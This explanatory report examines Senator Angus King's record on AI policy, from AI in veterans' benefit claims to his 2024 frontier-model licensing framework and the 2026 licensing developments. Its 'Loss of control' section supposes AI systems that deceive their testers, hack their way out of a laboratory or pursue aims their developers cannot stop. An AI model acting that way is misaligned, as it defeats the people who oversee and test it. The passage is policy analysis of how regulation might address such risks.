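King's most emphatic warning about AI concerned its use by the US government rather than by foreign adversaries. On 21 January 2025, at Doug Collins's confirmation hearing as Secretary of Veterans Affairs, King said that he did not want AI to decide whether veterans were entitled to benefits, "period". Collins would not rule out using AI to process claims faster, but promised that a person would always oversee the process.

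King was not satisfied, and *King Issues Warning of AI Harming Access to Veteran Benefits* (2025), from his office, gives his reasons: experience with AI in insurance had been poor, veterans might have to go to court to overturn a machine's decision, and the department would be tempted to replace staff with software he did not yet trust.

King accepts AI that gathers information or spots a problem, but objects when it decides what someone is owed. *King Pushes Top VA Officials to Reduce Benefit Claims Backlogs* (King's office, 2023) shows him urging the VA to expand a pilot program that had cut decision times by about 40 days. The program's software searched records, and employees made the decisions. In December 2025, he suggested that AI could check veterans' prescriptions for dangerous combinations (King's office, 2025).

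The department says it respects this line. An official, Margarita Devlin, told a House committee in April 2026 that its claims software "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim". She said the average processing time had fallen from 141 days to 81 since January 2025. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing, but Dems worry about errors* (2026) also reports a dispute about accuracy. The department said it decided over 94 percent of individual issues correctly, while Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out that only 83 percent of whole claims were free of errors.

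Both figures can be right. If a claim raises three issues and each has a 94 percent chance of a correct decision, the chance that the whole claim is decided correctly is about 83 percent. The lower figure is closer to what a veteran experiences, since roughly one claim in six contains a mistake. But neither figure shows whether the software caused the mistakes, and Devlin said accuracy was the highest in two years.

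Despite King's distinction, the software could still decide claims in practice. Devlin explained that it shows employees screens marking particular requirements as satisfied. An employee under pressure to work quickly may simply accept those results.

### Whether speed and caution conflict

King wants the Pentagon to adopt technology faster but also wants limits on AI, including the oversight of frontier models that he proposed in 2024. There is a good case that these aims conflict. If the first country to use a technology wins the war, every review that delays it makes defeat more likely. Harman made almost this argument to King when she blamed Congress for its "insistence on requirements and oversight". But if AI is not reliable enough to decide a disability claim, which a veteran can appeal, it is hard to see why it should choose a target, where a mistake may be irreversible. At the 2023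 hearing, Manchin said that people should stay involved in decisions to launch strikes.

In King's defense, he mostly wanted lasers and cheap drones sooner, and neither requires a frontier model. A country can buy drones quickly and still test its most powerful AI systems carefully. He has also defended testing within the military. For example, he objected to the staff cuts at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. He asked for both speed and human judgment on veterans' claims, and the 2023 pilot suggests that a department can have both.

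The defense is more convincing for what King has said so far than for where the technology is going. Drones increasingly use AI to navigate and find targets, and a general-purpose model that helps plan military operations could be the same model that King wants the government to oversee. He would then have to say how much delay he would accept for safety. King could have raised the issue at the March 2026 hearing, where Metz testified alongside Major General Steven Marks, the director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In the exchange his office published, King asked about prices and the injuries drones cause, but not about which decisions a drone should be allowed to make by itself.

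## The social media comparison and oversight of frontier AI

Politicians often argue that Congress should regulate AI early because it left social media alone for too long. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by warning that "we can't repeat the mistakes that we made on social media", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media* includes a similar warning about children from Senator Maria Cantwell. There is no reliable record of King making this argument.

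King came closest to the social media comparison in early 2023, when he spoke by video to students at Oak Hill High School in Wales, Maine. AI "is developing so fast that we don't know how to handle it", he told them, according to the Press Herald. He predicted that someone would soon be able to make a realistic video of him saying things he didn't believe and share it all over social media. He mentioned social media as a way to spread the fake, not as a lesson about what happens when Congress waits.

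King wants Congress to regulate social media. The Office of Senator Angus King's *King Cosponsors Bipartisan Legislation To Protect Kids from the Harmful Impacts* (2025) announced his support for the Kids Off Social Media Act, which would set minimum ages and stop platforms from using algorithms to target content to users under 17. He would probably agree with much of the comparison, though he did not say so.

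### Whether AI is like social media

The comparison depends on four premises: Congress held back from regulating social media, harm followed, earlier rules would have reduced that harm, and AI is similar to social media in the ways that matter.

Congress did mostly hold back from regulating social media. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 but never got a vote in the House, according to *Congress never regulated social media*, from the politics newsletter Wake Up To Politics. But "hands-off" isn't quite right, because Congress had already helped the industry in 1996 by passing Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

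There is also good evidence that social media harms young people. Juries in Los Angeles and Santa Fe recently found Meta and YouTube liable for such harm, according to Wake Up To Politics. Those verdicts settle only particular cases, and researchers still disagree about how much social media has contributed to the wider decline in teenagers' mental health. King's office cited a 17 percent rise in screen use among teens and tweens between 2019 and 2021, but that period included the pandemic, when many schools were closed and children would have spent more time on screens anyway.

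The third premise is the hardest to establish. The Institute for Family Studies' *Learning from Section 230* argues that families have had to bear harms that platforms facilitated, because the law left them little chance of holding the companies accountable. If so, the threat of lawsuits might have led to safer designs. But Congress did pass one early rule, a 1998 law requiring parents' consent before websites collect data from children under 13. The large platforms responded by banning children under 13, and many children lied about their age. Critics of repeal also point to free speech. According to IAPP's *Section 230 at 30*, Daphne Keller of Stanford told a Senate hearing that Section 230 had largely "happened to strike a balance", and several witnesses thought keeping it might be the least bad option.

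Another witness at that hearing described an important difference between AI and social media. A platform mostly hosts what other people write, while an AI company designs the model and chooses its training data. This difference weakens the comparison but strengthens the case for holding AI companies responsible.

The comparison is least useful for extreme risks. Social media's harms built up over years, so Congress had many chances to step in. Rules written after a biological attack would be too late to prevent it, which is a better argument for early rules than anything in the history of social media. But lawmakers would be writing those early rules for a disaster they have never seen, and could easily target the wrong thing.

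### The pause on state AI laws

In 2025 Congress considered a provision in that year's budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones, and slow the country in its competition with China. They had a point about frontier models, since a developer can't easily build a separate model for a single state such as Maine. But the provision included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

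*A New Section 230* (Carson, 2025) compares later plans of this kind to the immunity that Congress gave websites. In Maine, 39 state lawmakers signed a letter against the pause (Maine House Democrats, *39 state lawmakers sign letter calling on Sen. Collins*). They addressed it to Susan Collins rather than King, presumably because her vote on the budget bill was in doubt.

The Senate removed the pause on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep it, so King voted to remove it. The vote is weak evidence of King's own views, since Ted Cruz, who had championed the pause, also voted to remove it.

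### What the 2024 framework would require

King himself proposed federal rules. The 2024 framework was a letter to Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and the three other senators leading the Senate's work on AI, with a two-page outline attached. The Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024) published both. The four authors described the letter as an attempt to start a dialogue and left many details open.

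A model would be covered if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and it was either a broadly capable, general-purpose model or one intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The proposal took the compute threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and called for regular reviews of it. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but Congress could still write the number into law.

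The first duties would fall on companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power. They would report big customers to the oversight body and check who they were, particularly if they were foreign. The senators suggested taking the cutoff for this from the executive order too, which set it at 10²⁰ operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster of that size running at full speed would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

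Developers would notify the oversight body before training a frontier model. They would have to build in safeguards against the four extreme risks and protect the model from theft or an early leak. The body could also require reports on these steps.

The developer would need a license before releasing the model. The evaluation would consider only whether the safeguards against the four risks were sufficient. Licenses would be tiered, so that a low-risk model could be released as open source, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers or have limited public use.

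The senators offered four candidates for the oversight body:

- An interagency group modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies.
- The Commerce Department, using its standards institute and the bureau that runs export controls.
- The Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with nuclear secrets.
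- A new agency, on the grounds that frontier models don't fit neatly into any existing agency's job.

Whichever they chose, it would employ both AI scientists and specialists in the four risks.

### Problems with the compute threshold

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations exempts most of the industry, because few startups could have afforded that much computing. If leading AI chips run at about 40 percent of their top speed and rent for $2 to $3 an hour, roughly the price in 2024, that many operations would cost about $140 million to $210 million.

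But the framework could also miss some dangerous models, such as specialized biology models well below its computing threshold. The executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The framework did not adopt it, even though biological weapons are the first risk on its list.

Cheap foreign models pose the same difficulty. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that came up at the April 2025 cyber hearing, was built on DeepSeek-V3. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters a model uses at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters at each step and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold. An American license also wouldn't bind a Chinese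 developer. Much of the AI-assisted hacking in late 2026 relied on cheap open models, so the framework would have done little to stop it.

The framework is better suited to dangerous capabilities that models have yet to develop than to those they already have. The largest models usually acquire a capability first, and cheaper models acquire it some months later. Licensing the largest models could give defenders those months to prepare.

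### The evidence behind the framework

At the September 2023 energy hearing where King asked Rick Stevens about labels, Stevens also testified that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. King and three other senators quoted this warning in their letter to Schumer, along with one from Christopher Wray about AI-assisted hackers.

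Some of the senators' other evidence was weaker. They cited a preliminary RAND report on whether chatbots could help plan a biological attack, but RAND had published its final results in January 2024, three months before the letter. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans made with a chatbot's help and plans made with the internet alone. The senators did acknowledge that a dedicated person could already find much of the information online.

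The senators were writing about future models, though, so a weak result for 2023 models didn't refute them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone making such weapons. The senators were right to prepare for that possibility before the evidence was available.

### A letter to OpenAI and a bill

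King also signed a letter to OpenAI in July 2024 (The Maine Wire, 2024). Brian Schatz led the group of five senators, who asked about the company's safety work, its cybersecurity and its treatment of employees who raise concerns. They asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research, and whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release. They also asked it to confirm that it would not enforce agreements that barred former employees from criticizing it.

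Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, replied publicly that OpenAI was keeping the 20 percent commitment, was arranging early access for the government's AI Safety Institute, and had voided the agreements. These promises were voluntary. The framework would have made some of them legal duties, but it has no provisions on whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to tell a regulator that a company's safety report is wrong.

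The framework became a bill in December 2024. The Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act”* (2024) lists the same four senators and a fifth, Maggie Hassan. They added radiological threats to the list. The framework had omitted these threats, even though the April letter described a chatbot giving instructions for a dirty bomb. The bill also settled who would be in charge by creating an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

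The bill had no realistic chance of passing. King's office announced it on 20 December, and it expired two weeks later when that Congress ended. Mitt Romney, its lead sponsor, left the Senate at the same time.

### Which of King's hearing concerns carried over

The framework and King's hearing remarks overlap most clearly on cyberattacks. At hearings he mostly asked how to punish foreign governments that attack American networks. The framework would instead keep the most capable tools away from those governments by vetting foreign customers and protecting models from theft. It contains no threat of retaliation, so it belongs to the defensive side of the Solarium Commission's strategy.

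It has one advantage over deterrence. A terrorist group may not care about retaliation, but it still needs access to a model.

The senators' framework does not cover deception, the concern about AI that King expressed most directly. The senators mentioned disinformation and election integrity in their opening paragraph but left them to other legislation. The framework also omits his ideas about watermarking and naming foreign sources, and his later objection to letting AI decide veterans' claims. It gives biological and chemical weapons more prominence than they have in his published hearing exchanges.

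### Loss of control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than humans, criticized the framework for covering misuse by people with bad intentions but not loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and they can't stop it.

The criticism is fair. King's statement in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024) was about stopping "bad actors looking to cause harm". The licensing test is just as narrow. If an evaluator found that a model deceived its testers, the finding would count toward the licensing decision only if it affected one of the four risks. It might, since a model able to hack its way out of a laboratory is also a cyber threat, but the regulator would have to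 classify the problem that way.

The timing of the license is another weakness. A developer would need a license only before releasing a model, so it could use the model internally for months without one. A model that helps write its successor's code could do a lot of damage in that time.

Some of the duties would still help, because the government would know about large training runs in advance and the oversight body would have to tell Congress about new risks. Starting with misuse also made political sense, since senators who disagree about whether an AI system could escape human control can still agree that terrorists shouldn't get help with a bomb. But Congress hasn't yet passed this first law, and it would have to pass another to cover loss of control.

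### Whether licensing would slow innovation

The usual objection to licensing is that it delays useful products and helps China catch up. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, made a broader version of this argument in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026), writing that slowing innovation "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century". He was responding to a proposed moratorium on data centers, not a licensing plan.

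King and his co-authors anticipated the objection, writing that American companies must keep their advantage over foreign adversaries and that new rules must not shut out new entrants. The high threshold largely protects small companies, at least until computing gets cheaper.

The framework leaves large developers uncertain because it has no deadline for a decision, no appeal and no definition of a "sufficient" safeguard. A company planning an open model might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training and then learn that it could release the model only to vetted customers. A deadline and published tests would remove much of this uncertainty without weakening the safeguards.

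Delay is especially harmful in cybersecurity, because the people who fix flaws can find them with the same models attackers use. King wants faster adoption of military technology and has also called for "moving carefully, warily, and thoughtfully" on AI. A license for vetted customers could serve both aims by letting defenders use a model before the public does.

### Control of model releases in 2026

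In June 2026 the United States began something like licensing for frontier AI models without passing a law. President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

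"What they did was pretty extreme," King said of the Anthropic order, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*. He wanted to see the basis for the order and was "a little skeptical" because the administration was known to be hostile to the company. The administration and Anthropic had been feuding over the use of the company's models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

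King can support licensing and doubt this order without contradicting himself. Under the framework, officials would assess a model for four known risks before its release, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw models it had already released. Bennie Thompson, the top Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, complained to CyberScoop that political appointees were making the decisions and companies had to guess how to comply.

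But the framework might not have prevented this. It didn't address how to keep the oversight body independent of the president, and the senators' December bill put that body in the same department that later issued the order. An administration that disliked a company could have found the company's safeguards insufficient.

The government lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Information reported in "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (November 2026) that officials still would not disclose how the wider system worked.

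### The new bills in Congress

Congress did little about AI before the midterm elections. In late September the only measure with a plausible chance of passing was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, Semafor reported, while Representative Ro Khanna wanted certification of new models and a new federal agency.

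By 4 December there were three major proposals, which Transformer (December 2026) compared in "The strongest AI bills yet". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to the framework King proposed in 2024, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is looser and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest beyond the framework. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These provisions address loss of control much more directly than the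 framework did, although most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

King's position on all three is unclear. His office's *Press Releases* page lists 20 announcements from 29 September to 20 November 2026, on subjects from shipbuilding to vaccines, and none of the headlines or summaries mentions AI. He may have commented elsewhere.

King will soon have a better chance to act. Democrats won control of the Senate in November and are debating how to pass AI guardrails quickly in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). On 12 November King backed Schumer's return as majority leader. King and his colleagues had addressed the 2024 letter to Schumer.
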